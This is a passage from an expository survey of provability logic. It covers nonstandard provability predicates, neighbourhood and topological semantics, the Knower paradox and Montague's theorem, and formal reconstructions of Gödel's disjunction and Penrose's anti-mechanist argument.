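Neighbourhood frames still impose one form of logical omniscience. If φ and ψ are true at the same worlds, then □φ and □ψ have the same truth value, so every neighbourhood frame obeys rule E, "from φ ↔ ψ infer □φ ↔ □ψ". An agent can fail to draw a conclusion from two things it knows, but if it knows a sentence, it also knows every logically equivalent sentence, however long.

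This limitation is serious for arithmetic. If the numbers in every world are the ordinary ones, all arithmetical truths correspond to the same set, the set of all worlds. The agent then knows every arithmetical truth if that set is on its list, and otherwise knows none, not even 0=0. Dropping accessibility does not solve the problem that Shapiro raised for possible worlds. To describe an agent that knows some arithmetical truths and not others, we still need nonstandard numbers, impossible worlds or lists of sentences.

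### Different predicates for the same theorems

A provability predicate for PA is an arithmetical formula Pr(x) such that PA proves Pr(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem of PA. The usual one is Prov(x), but □ can stand for any provability predicate. All of them satisfy necessitation, but some violate distribution or internal necessitation, the other two derivability conditions.

*Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2026) describes a very simple example from Andrzej Mostowski as "x is provable, and x is not the code of 0=1". Since PA does not prove 0=1, the extra clause excludes no theorem. But with □ read this way, PA easily proves ¬□(0=1), the sentence that usually expresses PA's consistency.

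Distribution fails for this predicate. If it held, □(0=0 → 0=1) and □(0=0) would together imply □(0=1) in PA. Since PA proves □(0=0) and ¬□(0=1), it would also prove ¬□(0=0 → 0=1). That sentence means that PA does not prove 0=0 → 0=1, so PA would prove its own consistency in the usual sense, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Rule E fails too. PA proves that 0=1 and 0=2 are equivalent, and it proves ¬□(0=1). But it does not prove ¬□(0=2), because this formula again amounts to ordinary consistency. No neighbourhood frame can represent this difference.

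J. Barkley Rosser's predicates, which he introduced to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, are less artificial. On his reading, □φ means "some number codes a proof of φ, and no number up to that one codes a proof of ¬φ". Because PA is consistent, it never proves both a sentence and its negation, so this predicate is also true of exactly the theorems of PA.

With a Rosser predicate □, PA proves ¬□φ whenever it refutes φ. Suppose n codes a proof of ¬φ. Then a proof of φ with a code of n or more does not count. Only finitely many numbers are smaller than n, so PA can prove that none of them codes a proof of φ. In particular, PA refutes 0=1, so it proves ¬□(0=1).

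This does not contradict Gödel's second theorem, which applies to predicates that satisfy all three derivability conditions. Kurahashi (2019) explains in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that no Rosser predicate can satisfy both distribution and internal necessitation. Claudio Bernardi, Franco Montagna and Toshiyasu Arai found Rosser predicates that satisfy distribution, and Arai found others that satisfy internal necessitation. David Guaspari and Solovay found some that satisfy neither. Which conditions hold depends on the formula used to express "y codes a proof of x".

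Kurahashi also constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy the conditions Hilbert and Bernays listed in 1939. Those conditions prevent PA from proving the general statement that no sentence is provable together with its negation, but Kurahashi's examples show that PA can still prove ¬□(0=1). The two statements are equivalent for the usual predicate, so either can be called "consistency".

### Which combinations are impossible

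In arithmetic, P becomes ¬□(0=1), and D becomes the schema ¬(□φ ∧ □¬φ) for all sentences φ. One argument shows how much of Gödel's second theorem still holds without distribution. Let σ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to ¬□σ, and suppose □ satisfies internal necessitation, so that □σ implies □□σ.

- If C also holds, □σ implies □(σ ∧ □σ). PA refutes σ ∧ □σ, so by necessitation it proves □¬(σ ∧ □σ). Under D, it would follow that □σ is false.
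- If E holds, □□σ implies □¬σ, because PA proves that □σ is equivalent to ¬σ. Under D, □σ would again be false.
- If C and E both hold, □(σ ∧ □σ) implies □(0=1), because PA refutes σ ∧ □σ. Here P is enough to make □σ false.

If PA proved the consistency principle used in any of these cases, it would prove ¬□σ. It would then prove σ and, by necessitation, □σ, which contradicts ¬□σ. Kurahashi proved these versions of the theorem in earlier work, and they explain why Mostowski's predicate is possible. That predicate satisfies internal necessitation and C, and PA proves P for it but not every instance of D.

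*Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports a Rosser predicate that satisfies internal necessitation and the rule "from φ → ψ infer □φ → □ψ". This rule implies E, so by the argument above, PA proves P for that predicate but cannot prove D.

### Building a predicate from a neighbourhood model

A modal logic belongs to a provability predicate if its theorems are exactly the formulas for which PA proves every translation in which □ stands for that predicate. Solovay proved that GL belongs to the usual predicate. Kogure asked which logics belong to predicates that satisfy E but may not satisfy distribution.

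The weakest such logic, EN, adds the rules E and necessitation to propositional logic. Adding C to EN gives ECN, P gives ENP, D gives END, and C and P together give ECNP. Kogure proves that each of these five logics is the provability logic of some provability predicate. The proof embeds neighbourhood models directly in arithmetic, whereas earlier proofs for other weak logics used relations between worlds.

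The proof starts with David Lewis's result that any formula these logics do not prove is false at some world in a finite neighbourhood model of the right type. We list one such model for each unprovable formula and number all their worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on, without using any number twice.

As in Solovay's proof, a function h starts at 0. Suppose that at some step the theorems PA has proved so far imply, by propositional logic, that h never reaches j, for some j other than 0. Then h jumps to the least such j and stays there. If h ever jumped to j, PA would prove both that h reaches j and that it does not. So h leaves 0 only if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, h stays at 0, but PA cannot prove that it does.

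The new provability predicate uses a program g that lists sentences. □φ means "g lists φ". While h is at 0, g lists the theorems of PA in the usual order. If h jumps to a world i, g stops doing this and adds only a finite batch of sentences, which depends on the neighbourhoods of i. A sentence φ enters the batch if there is a neighbourhood V of i for which PA has already proved two things about the worlds of i's model:

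- For each world j in V, if h reaches j, then φ.
- For each world j outside V, if h reaches j, then ¬φ.

In other words, PA has already proved that φ is true at exactly the worlds in V. The batch also includes sentences that PA has already proved equivalent to earlier theorems or to sentences in the batch, so the predicate satisfies E. For ECN and ECNP, the batch also includes conjunctions of sentences already listed.

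A letter p translates to "h reaches a world where p is true", and A* is the translation of A. Kogure shows by induction that PA proves "if h reaches i, then A*" when A is true at i, and "if h reaches i, then ¬A*" when A is false there. In the important case, □B, if □B is true at i, the set of worlds where B is true is one of i's neighbourhoods, so B* enters the batch. If □B is false at i, this set differs from every neighbourhood V of i. For B* to enter the batch through V, PA would have to have proved, for some world j in only one of the two sets, that if h reaches j, then both B* and ¬B* hold. PA would then have ruled out h reaching j, so h would already have jumped.

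Suppose A is false at world i. PA proves that if h reaches i, then ¬A* holds. If PA also proved A*, it would prove that h never reaches i, and h would leave 0. Since h stays at 0, PA does not prove A*.

Because h is always 0, g lists exactly the theorems of PA. All of Kogure's predicates therefore apply to the same sentences as the usual provability predicate. They differ only in how they would behave if PA were inconsistent, and this affects their logic because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

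### From the logic N upwards

The weakest logic of provability predicates is N, the pure logic of necessitation. It adds only the rule "from φ infer □φ" to propositional logic. Melvin Fitting, Wiktor Marek and Mirosław Truszczyński introduced it, and Kurahashi proved that it contains exactly the principles that hold for all provability predicates.

N lacks rule E, so neighbourhood frames do not suit it. Fitting and his co-authors gave N a semantics in which every formula has its own accessibility relation. □φ is true at x if φ is true at every world accessible from x by φ's relation. Two equivalent formulas can have different relations, so one can be "provable" at x while the other is not.

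Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) surveyed the logics above N in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*. The table combines their classification with their 2026 results. A 4 at the end of a name means the logic includes □φ → □□φ, and an initial M means it has the rule "from φ → ψ infer □φ → □ψ". K is the weakest normal modal logic, KD is K plus D, and KT is K plus factivity.

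| Logics that include | Belong to some predicate | Belong to none | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessitation only, with or without P, D and 4 | N, NP, ND, N4, NP4, ND4 | | |
| C | CN, CNP, CND, CN4, CNP4 | CND4 | |
| E | EN, ENP, END, ECN, ECNP | | EN4, ENP4, ECN4, END4 |
| M | MN, MNP, MND, MN4, MNP4 | | MND4 |
| Distribution | K, KD, GL | K4, KT | |

K4 is not the logic of any provability predicate. Its principles correspond to the three derivability conditions, and any predicate that satisfies those also satisfies Löb's theorem. The predicate's logic therefore includes GL, which is stronger than K4. Montague showed that no provability predicate has a logic that includes KT. This rules out S4, so using a less usual provability predicate would not have given Gödel the reading of S4 he was looking for in 1933.

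The argument with σ above rules out CND4 but does not settle END4. It shows that no predicate satisfies E, internal necessitation and D together. But a predicate can have END4 as its logic without satisfying E for every pair of equivalent sentences. It only has to treat two sentences alike when their equivalence is an instance of a theorem of END4. The argument applies E to □σ and ¬σ, whose equivalence comes from the diagonal lemma, so a predicate that distinguished them might still satisfy every principle of END4. MND4 is undecided for the same reason.

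The cases EN4, ENP4 and ECN4 remain open. Self-reference turns K4 into GL, and Kogure does not know whether it also forces further principles on a predicate that satisfies E and internal necessitation. Neighbourhood models for these logics are also hard to embed in arithmetic, because the condition for 4 concerns the lists of many worlds at once.

Kogure and Kurahashi settled NP, ND, NP4 and ND4 in the 2025 paper. ND4 required a new kind of Rosser predicate. Arai's predicate satisfies the principles of ND4, but it also treats φ and ¬¬φ alike, which ND4 does not require. Kogure and Kurahashi therefore used an ordinary Rosser predicate for arithmetical sentences that are translations of modal formulas, and Arai's method for all others.

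The logics with C but without E needed another semantics. In Kogure and Kurahashi's 2026 paper, each point has a set of formulas and a rule for extending that set. □φ is true at the point if φ is in the extended set, and C holds if the set contains the conjunction of any two of its members. The truth of □φ depends on the formula itself instead of on the worlds where φ is true, much as knowledge does in models that list the sentences an agent is aware of. □φ and □ψ can therefore differ in truth value even when φ and ψ are equivalent, but the semantics explains little about why a sentence counts as provable.

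### Is "provable" ambiguous?

A fixed theory determines which sentences are provable, but the modal principles that hold of □ also depend on the formula □ stands for. The logic may be GL, KD, ENP or something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that provability in a fixed theory has a single, unproblematic meaning therefore needs a qualification.

One can reply that only the usual predicate means "provable". Prov(x) follows the definition of a proof step by step, whereas Rosser's predicate adds a comparison with proofs of the negation, which the definition does not include. This is a good reason to regard GL as the logic of provability in PA, but it relies on what the formula means, and the list of theorems alone would not support it. Saying that K means "provable in PA" therefore does not determine K's logic unless one also names the predicate.

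### Topological models of GL

GL has a topological semantics as well as an adequate Kripke semantics. A topology on a set of points specifies which subsets are open. The empty set and the whole set are open, and so are all unions of open sets and the intersection of any two. □φ is true at x if there is an open set containing x in which φ is true at every point except perhaps x. ◊φ is true at x if every open set containing x contains another point where φ is true, which means that x is a limit point of the set where φ is true.

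In the 1970s, Harold Simmons and Leo Esakia independently found that the spaces that obey Löb's axiom are the scattered spaces (Beklemishev and Gabelaia 2012, *Topological interpretations of provability logic*). In a scattered space, every nonempty set of points has an isolated member, one that some open set separates from all the other members.

Suppose □p → p is true everywhere in a scattered space but p is false somewhere. Then the set of points where p is false has an isolated member y. Some open set contains y and no other point where p is false, so □p is true at y. But p is false at y, so □p → p is false there too, which contradicts the assumption. So p is true everywhere, and a similar argument inside an open set gives Löb's axiom. This argument uses an isolated point where the corresponding argument for Kripke frames for GL uses a last world where p is false.

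Esakia proved that GL is the logic of all scattered spaces. This follows quickly from GL's completeness for finite trees, because each tree becomes a scattered space if we call a set open whenever it contains every world accessible from its members. Merab Abashidze and Andreas Blass later proved that GL is also the logic of a single natural space, the ordinals below ω^ω with their usual order topology.

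Spaces can also satisfy infinite sets of formulas that no Kripke frame for GL can. One example is the earlier set ◊p₀, □(p₀ → ◊p₁), □(p₁ → ◊p₂) and so on, which would require an infinite chain in a Kripke frame. A space that satisfies it has a point x and, separately, a finite chain of worlds of each length. Within a chain, each world can access the later ones. The variable pₙ is true at world n, counting from 0, of every chain that has one. An open set containing x must include all but finitely many of the chains, and an open set containing a world in a chain must include all later worlds in that chain.

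Every open set around x contains worlds where p₀ is true, so ◊p₀ is true at x. To make □(pₙ → ◊pₙ₊₁) true at x, we only need to leave out the chains that end at world n or earlier. There are finitely many of these for each n, so every formula in the set is true at x. No chain is infinite, and the space is scattered. In a Kripke frame, we could not leave out different chains for different formulas, because □ would always refer to the same accessible worlds.

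This is an instance of a general result. As *Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Uncountable Languages* (2026) states, GL is strongly complete for scattered spaces, so any formula that follows from a set of premises, even an infinite one, in all these spaces has a proof in GL from those premises.

### Topological models of GLP

For GLP, with its many provability operators [n], the advantage is greater, because no class of Kripke frames fits it. Beklemishev and Gabelaia (2011), in *Topological completeness of the provability logic GLP*, give each operator its own scattered topology on the same set of points. Two conditions connect the topologies:

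- Every set that is open in topology n is also open in topology n+1. This makes [n]φ → [n+1]φ valid.
- For every set of points, the set of its limit points in topology n is open in topology n+1. This makes ¬[n]φ → [n+1]¬[n]φ valid.

Any neighbourhood frame on which GLP is valid has this form, so the topologies are not an extra assumption. Beklemishev and Gabelaia prove that GLP is complete for these spaces. Shamkanov extends the result to infinite sets of premises.

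The most natural examples start with the order topology on the ordinals and form each further topology by making the sets of limit points open. In the second topology, the first limit point is ℵ₁, the first uncountable cardinal. The third topology has a limit point only if a certain cardinal exists, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute its existence. If it has none, [2]⊥ is true everywhere in these spaces, although it is not a theorem of GLP. Beklemishev and Gabelaia avoid the problem by constructing other topologies, for which the standard axioms suffice. *Completeness of the Gödel–Löb Provability Logic for Finite Derived Ordinal Topologies* (2026) recalls that it is consistent with set theory for the first two ordinal topologies to have exactly the two-operator part of GLP as their logic.

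### Quantifiers and the Barcan formula

The Barcan formula, ∀xKφ → K∀xφ, is valid in any Kripke frame whose worlds all have the same domain. In 2006 Horacio Arló-Costa and Eric Pacuit showed that neighbourhood frames with a single domain can be complete for normal systems of quantified modal logic that lack the formula.

The formula can fail in a lottery with infinitely many tickets. Ticket n wins at world n, for every natural number n, and no ticket wins at a further world w. The list of w contains the sets that include w and all but finitely many of the other worlds. The list of each world n contains every set that includes n. All the S4 principles hold. At w, the agent knows of each ticket that it loses, because this is true at every world but one. But the agent does not know that all tickets lose, because this is true only at w.

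*Topological Completeness of the Predicate Modal Calculus QGL with Non-Well-Founded Derivations* (2026) interprets quantified GL using scattered spaces with a single domain. Its derivations may have infinite branches. It proves completeness with respect to truth in these spaces, so it does not conflict with Vardanyan's theorem, which is about what PA proves.

Epistemic Arithmetic also omits the Barcan formula, but the lottery example does not explain why. The counterexample there was the consistency of PA. An agent may know, for each number, that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, without knowing that no number does. If every world contains the ordinary numbers, the general statement is true at exactly the same worlds as 0=0, so any agent that knows 0=0 also knows that PA is consistent.

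## What goes wrong when knowledge is a predicate of sentences, and can it be repaired?

The frames discussed so far interpret an operator, but general claims about an agent's knowledge need the predicate Know(x). For example, Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, considers an agent who believes that it knows everything another agent knows, written ∀x(Know₂(x) → Know₁(x)). Perlis, in *Languages with Self Reference II*, argues that a reasoner should be able to represent that it has a false belief without identifying which one. Halbach and Welch, in *Necessities and necessary truths*, give a similar example for necessity, "All laws of physics are necessary."

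The diagonal lemma also applies to Know(x), and two derivations show which principles of knowledge then lead to a contradiction.

### The Knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the Knower paradox in 1960. It concerns a sentence D that means "the agent knows that this sentence is false". The version in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, by de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), uses three principles:

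- Factivity: Know(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. Call this conditional E.
- Known factivity: Know(⌜E⌝).
- Closure: if ¬D is derivable from E and the agent knows E, then the agent knows ¬D.

The contradiction takes seven lines.

1. D ↔ Know(⌜¬D⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Know(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D, by factivity. This is E.
3. D → ¬D, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬D, from line 3.
5. Know(⌜E⌝), by known factivity.
6. Know(⌜¬D⌝), by closure, because lines 1 to 4 derive ¬D from E using only arithmetic and logic.
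7. D, from lines 1 and 6, which contradicts line 4.

The argument uses one instance of each principle and no introspection. According to de Vos and colleagues, philosophers accept factivity but still disagree about closure and about whether to change the language to rule out sentences like D. Rejecting closure is reasonable for people, who overlook many consequences of what they know, but it is not an option for the agent of Epistemic Arithmetic (EA), whose knowledge is assumed to be closed under logic.

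### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Montague published a shorter derivation of a contradiction, which Stern credits to both Montague and John Myhill in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*. It uses factivity for every sentence, Know(⌜φ⌝) → φ, and the rule of necessitation, which lets one infer Know(⌜φ⌝) after proving φ.

1. M ↔ ¬Know(⌜M⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Know(⌜M⌝) → M, by factivity.
3. Know(⌜M⌝) → ¬Know(⌜M⌝), from lines 1 and 2.
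4. ¬Know(⌜M⌝), from line 3.
5. M, from lines 1 and 4.
6. Know(⌜M⌝), by necessitation, which contradicts line 4.

Rejecting closure does not block the contradiction, because no line of the derivation uses closure. The usual provability predicate for PA satisfies necessitation, but no contradiction follows because, by Löb's theorem, PA does not prove factivity for it.

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a similar problem arises for belief, even though beliefs can be false. The assumptions, as Bolander lists them, are that the agent believes the theorems of arithmetic, believes ψ whenever it believes both φ and "if φ, then ψ", and never believes a contradiction. It also believes every sentence of the form "if I believe φ, then φ", and whenever it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe M".

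- The agent believes this equivalence, and it believes "if I believe M, then M". Together these imply M, so it believes M.
- By introspection, it believes that it believes M.
- Since M implies that the agent does not believe M, the agent believes this too, so it believes a contradiction.

### Why the operator escapes

Montague's two principles are consistent for the operator K, because both hold when Kφ just means φ. His derivation fails at line 1, since the diagonal lemma needs a formula with a variable for code numbers, and K does not apply to code numbers.

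However, if the agent knows its own code e, the formula "x ∈ W_e" can replace the predicate, and Montague's argument works again, as in Alexander's version of Reinhardt's refutation. Grim also argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that using an operator is not enough to avoid the Knower paradox.

### Restricting the axioms

In 1988 the computer scientists des Rivières and Levesque defended the predicate by asserting its axioms only for sentences called regular, in which Know applies only to the explicit code of a regular formula. Bolander gives "the agent knows Mike's telephone number" as an example of a regular sentence, and "the user believes that the system utters only what it believes" as one that isn't regular. The
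 second sentence applies a belief predicate to a variable, because it contains the claim that, for every sentence x, if the system utters x, the system believes x.

Montague's sentence M is not regular either. In the proof of the diagonal lemma, M has the form ¬Know(d(m)), where d(m) is a calculation that yields the code of M. The restricted theory therefore does not include Know(⌜M⌝) → M, and the derivation stops at line 2.

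Des Rivières and Levesque proved that the restricted axioms are consistent by translating them from a modal logic with an operator. Bolander gives a different proof, using a structure in which Know(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ is true for every regular φ. This works for the same reason that K can mean truth, which is that each Know inside a regular sentence applies to a sentence with fewer nested occurrences of Know, so one can settle their truth values from the inside out. But the agent in this structure knows every true regular sentence, so the proof does not explain what knowledge is.

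The restriction also excludes the general claims that were the reason for wanting a predicate. Morreau and Kraus recovered some of them in 1998 by adding a predicate P and allowing quantifiers that range only over sentences that satisfy P. In Bolander's structure, P applies to exactly the regular sentences. The user can then believe that the system believes every regular sentence it utters. Bolander extends the class again, to formulas where Know(x) can appear without P as long as it is not inside a negation.

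De Vos and colleagues assess solutions using criteria from the philosopher Susan Haack. A solution should provide a consistent theory and give a reason, independent of the paradox, for rejecting a principle. It should also block closely related paradoxes without blocking reasoning we want to keep. The restriction to regular sentences provides a consistent theory. It does less well at giving an independent reason, because it does not explain why someone could know M without M being true.

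C. Anthony Anderson proposed a hierarchy of predicates Know₀, Know₁ and so on, each applying only to sentences about lower ones. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, objects that the hierarchy is hard to motivate and excludes useful self-reference. For example, one can define common knowledge of φ self-referentially, as everyone knowing both φ and that φ is common knowledge.

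### Possible worlds for a predicate

In *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates* (2003), Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch studied a different approach, which gives the predicate truth conditions. Their subject is necessity, so let Nec(x) mean that the sentence with code x is necessary. The definition in the lecture slides *Possible Worlds* uses a frame of worlds, as for an operator. Each world has the standard interpretation of the rest of the language, a truth value for a sentence letter p, and a set of sentences to which Nec applies. At each world w, this set must contain exactly the sentences that are true at every world accessible from w.

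This condition resembles the clause for the operator □, but the clause for □ is a definition, since the truth of □φ depends on the shorter formula φ. The predicate Nec can apply to the code of any sentence, including the one in which it occurs, so the condition may be impossible to satisfy.

Let λ be the sentence "this sentence is not necessary", so that λ ↔ ¬Nec(⌜λ⌝). Suppose there is only one world, and it is accessible from itself. If λ is true there, it is true at every accessible world, so Nec(⌜λ⌝) is true and λ is false. If λ is false there, Nec(⌜λ⌝) is false and λ is true. So Nec has no interpretation on this frame.

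Now take two worlds, a and b, where b is accessible from a and neither world has access to any other. No world is accessible from b, so every sentence counts as necessary at b. This determines the truth value of every sentence at b, and λ is false there. At a, Nec applies to exactly the sentences true at b. Since λ is not one of them, λ is true at a.

| Sentence | At b | At a |
|---|---|---|
| 0=1 | false | false |
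| Nec(⌜0=1⌝) | true | false |
| Nec(⌜Nec(⌜0=1⌝)⌝) | true | true |
| Nec(⌜λ⌝) | true | false |
| λ | false | true |

The same method can be used on any frame without an infinite chain of worlds, each accessible from the one before, by starting at the worlds with no accessible worlds and working backwards. *Possible Worlds* proves that such frames are exactly those on which Nec has an interpretation for every assignment of truth values to p. The theorem does not settle which other frames allow an interpretation for particular assignments.

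The proof that no other frame works for every assignment uses Löb's theorem. If a frame has an infinite chain, let p be false at the worlds in the chain and true elsewhere. From Nec one can define a predicate Nec* that means "true at every world reachable in one or more steps". If Nec had an interpretation, Nec* would obey Löb's axiom. Nec*(⌜p⌝) → p is true at every world, because any world where p is false can reach another such world or itself. By Löb's axiom, Nec*(⌜p⌝) would then be true everywhere, which is impossible because every world in the chain can reach a world where p is false.

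The paradox can also arise when no world has access to itself. Suppose there is a world for each natural number, and each world has access to all later ones. Then λ is false at n exactly if it is true at every later world. If λ were false at n, it would be true at n+1 and at every world after that. But λ can be true at n+1 only if it is false at some later world, so λ can't be false anywhere. If it is true everywhere, however, it is true at every world later than n, which makes it false at n. Halbach and Leigh (2024), in *Possible-Worlds Semantics*, conclude that most of these paradoxes come from ill-foundedness (infinite chains like this one) rather than circularity.

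This semantics does not preserve factivity, which knowledge requires. Factivity fails at b in the table, where Nec(⌜0=1⌝) is true and 0=1 is false. It also fails at a, where Nec(⌜0=1⌝) is false but Nec is true of it. Changing the frame does not help, because any sentence true at every world is also necessary at every world, so if factivity were true everywhere, Montague's argument would produce a contradiction. The frames that always work are those of GL, except that they need not be transitive, so the semantics suits a provability predicate better than a knowledge predicate.

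### Defining knowledge through truth

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, traces the contradiction to a hidden assumption about truth. Factivity is the claim that whatever the agent knows is true. Formalizing it as Know(⌜φ⌝) → φ, without a truth predicate, assumes that φ and True(⌜φ⌝) are always interchangeable. This assumption fails for the liar sentence L, which the diagonal lemma provides and which is equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝).

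Stern restates factivity as ∀x(Know(x) → True(x)) and lets one infer Know(⌜φ⌝) only from a proof of True(⌜φ⌝). Both principles hold if Know is read as truth, so adding them to a consistent theory of truth keeps it consistent.

Different theories of truth block Montague's argument at different lines. Stern uses KF, which axiomatizes Saul Kripke's account of truth and includes True(⌜φ⌝) → φ. Stern's theory still proves M, but the argument stops at line 6, which would require a proof of True(⌜M⌝). Gorbow instead uses a theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. His agents know everything the theory proves, but it does not prove True(⌜M⌝) → M, so the argument stops at line 2. The theory still proves that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agents know this.

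In Gorbow's theory, however, the simple form of introspection, Know(⌜φ⌝) → Know(⌜Know(⌜φ⌝)⌝), leads to a contradiction. Let D be the sentence from the Knower paradox. If the agent knew ¬D, it would know that it knew ¬D, and so it would know D. It would then know a contradiction, which is impossible because contradictions are not true. So the agent does not know ¬D, which means D is false. But the theory has proved ¬D, so by necessitation the agent does know ¬D. Gorbow therefore uses a different version of introspection.

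He proves consistency with possible worlds that may be accessible from themselves. Each world starts with a set of sentences that count as true, such as the theorems of a suitable theory, and Know applies to the sentences that count as true at all accessible worlds. He then revises the sets repeatedly, and at each stage True applies to the sentences that were true at the previous stage. If accessibility is reflexive, any finite part of the theory is true at every world after enough revisions. The theory is therefore consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only a finite part of it. But the process does not always settle on one interpretation. At a single world accessible from itself, the truth value of M changes at every revision.

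One can also define the predicate by combining an operator with truth, an idea Gorbow traces to Kripke. Know(x) then means K True(x), "the agent knows that x is true". This allows general claims because True(x) takes a variable. K keeps its usual axioms, and factivity for the predicate, K True(x) → True(x), is an instance of factivity for K. Any restrictions needed to avoid paradox apply only to truth. Gorbow reports that Stern reduced a theory of a necessity predicate to a theory of this kind, in which necessity is □True(x).

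The definition explains why the predicate is consistent, given that the operator and the theory of truth are consistent. But it does not specify what makes K True(x) true, so K still needs an interpretation. If K ranges over worlds that all contain the ordinary numbers, the agent again knows every truth of arithmetic.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel thought solving these paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. He believed he had proved only the disjunction from his 1951 lecture, that either the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical truths are absolutely undecidable.

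To prove it, suppose a formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences the mind can prove. These sentences are all true, so by Gödel's first theorem there is a true sentence that F neither proves nor refutes, and the mind cannot prove or refute it either.

Koellner reports that Reinhardt proved the disjunction in EA with an added truth predicate that applies only to sentences not containing it. In this theory, "the agent knows the sentence with code x" means that putting K in front of that sentence produces a true sentence. Reinhardt also showed that the theory is consistent with the claim that the mind is a machine, so the theory does not prove that the mind is not a machine.

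Lucas had tried to prove this by assuming that the mind can tell which formal systems are consistent. Koellner explains why this assumption is too strong. If a claim states that every number has some property one can check by calculation, then the claim is true exactly when PA plus the claim is consistent. If the claim is false, PA can refute it by calculating a counterexample, so the combined theory is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the theory is consistent. A mind that could judge the consistency of every system could therefore decide every claim of this kind. No machine can do that, so Lucas was assuming what he set out to prove.

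### Penrose's second argument

In 1994 Penrose published a new argument that does not assume this ability. Stern reconstructs it step by step. Suppose that F proves exactly the sentences a mathematician knows, and call this supposition S. Penrose expresses S as "I am F".

1. If S is true, everything F proves is true, because everything the mathematician knows is true.
2. Let F′ be F with S as an extra axiom. If S is true, everything F′ proves is true.
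3. Let G′ be the Gödel sentence of F′, which is true exactly if F′ does not prove it. If S is true, F′ does not prove G′, since it would then prove a falsehood. So if S is true, G′ is true.
4. The mathematician has now proved S → G′, and therefore knows it.
5. If S is true, F proves everything the mathematician knows, including S → G′. Since S is an axiom of F′, F′ proves G′, which contradicts line 3.

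So S is false, and since F could be any formal system, the mathematician is not a machine.

The argument needs type-free notions of knowledge and truth, which can apply to sentences about knowledge and truth. S contains Know, and in line 4 the mathematician knows a sentence containing S. If factivity covered only arithmetical sentences, line 2 would fail because S is not arithmetical. Penrose also holds that mathematicians know that whatever they know is true. This claim is about truth, and because they know it, it must also be true.

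Lines 1 and 4 use factivity and necessitation, the two principles in Montague's theorem. David Chalmers and Stewart Shapiro had already pointed out that these principles are inconsistent. They prove that the mind is not a machine only because, being inconsistent, they prove every sentence.

Stern then tests a version Koellner formulated with an explicit truth predicate. It assumes ∀x(Know(x) → True(x)), necessitation and φ → True(⌜φ⌝). Line 2 also requires truth to be closed under inference, because F′ includes everything that follows from F and S, and Line 3 requires arithmetical sentences to be true in the usual sense. With these additions, the principles are again inconsistent. If the liar sentence L held, then True(⌜L⌝) would follow, which contradicts L. So ¬L holds, which gives both True(⌜L⌝) and True(⌜¬L⌝). True(⌜0=1⌝) follows by closure, and 0=1 then follows by the requirement on arithmetical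 sentences.

Without closure, the principles are consistent but do not support Penrose's conclusion. Stern shows this with structures in which True applies to the arithmetical truths and to every non-arithmetical sentence, while Know applies to the theorems of a theory whose theorems a machine can list.

Another possible repair, restricting factivity, necessitation and φ → True(⌜φ⌝) to sentences that do not contain True, fails because Montague's M contains Know but not True and so still produces the contradiction. Stern concludes that no consistent theory lets one formalize Penrose's argument in a straightforward way. This does not rule out a different argument for Penrose's conclusion.

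### DTK and later readings

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, studies the argument in a consistent theory, DTK. It adds a knowledge predicate to DT, Solomon Feferman's theory of determinate truth. A determinate sentence is one that can be true or false, unlike the liar. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, describe the main principles:

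- True(⌜φ⌝) → φ holds for every sentence φ, but φ → True(⌜φ⌝) holds only for determinate ones.
- Know(⌜φ⌝) → φ holds for every sentence φ.
- After proving φ, one can infer Know(⌜φ⌝) only if one can also prove that φ is determinate.

Koellner shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. If S covers every sentence in the language, it is not determinate, so we cannot infer in line 4 that the mathematician knows S → G′. If S covers only arithmetical sentences, it is determinate, but line 5 fails because S → G′ is not arithmetical, so S no longer implies that F proves it.

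DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but neither proves nor refutes either half. This is still true when Koellner strengthens the principles for absolute provability, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

Stern's 2018 paper tests this with KF. Suppose that the sentences the mind can prove are exactly the theorems of some system that includes classical logic. The system proves L ∨ ¬L, so this sentence is known and therefore true. In KF, a disjunction is true only if one of its parts is, so True(⌜L⌝) or True(⌜¬L⌝) holds. Each implies ¬L. But ¬L is equivalent to True(⌜L⌝), which implies L. This is a contradiction, so no such system exists.

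The argument is valid, but it depends on a peculiarity of KF, which proves L ∨ ¬L and also proves that this sentence is not true. Any system with classical logic therefore proves sentences that are not true according to KF, whatever human minds are like. Stern's theory also cannot prove that the argument's conclusion, that the mind is not a machine, is true. Stern finds the argument unconvincing for these reasons in his paper on Penrose.

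Corradini and Galvan find a similar gap between proof and truth in DTK. They hold that DTK proves that no formal system matches the mind on every sentence in the language. But this statement is not determinate, so one cannot then prove that it is known or true. The version about arithmetic is determinate, and Koellner shows that it is independent.

Corradini and Galvan also argue that if F matches the mind on arithmetic, the mind knows some determinate, non-arithmetical sentence that F does not prove. They conclude that mind and machine always differ somewhere. But line 2 of Penrose's reasoning relied on F matching everything the mathematician knows. Matching on arithmetic does not guarantee that F's other theorems are true, so their result needs more support than Penrose's reasoning provides. Even with that support, the result would not show that the mind is better at mathematics. They accept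 that a machine might prove arithmetical sentences the mind cannot know.

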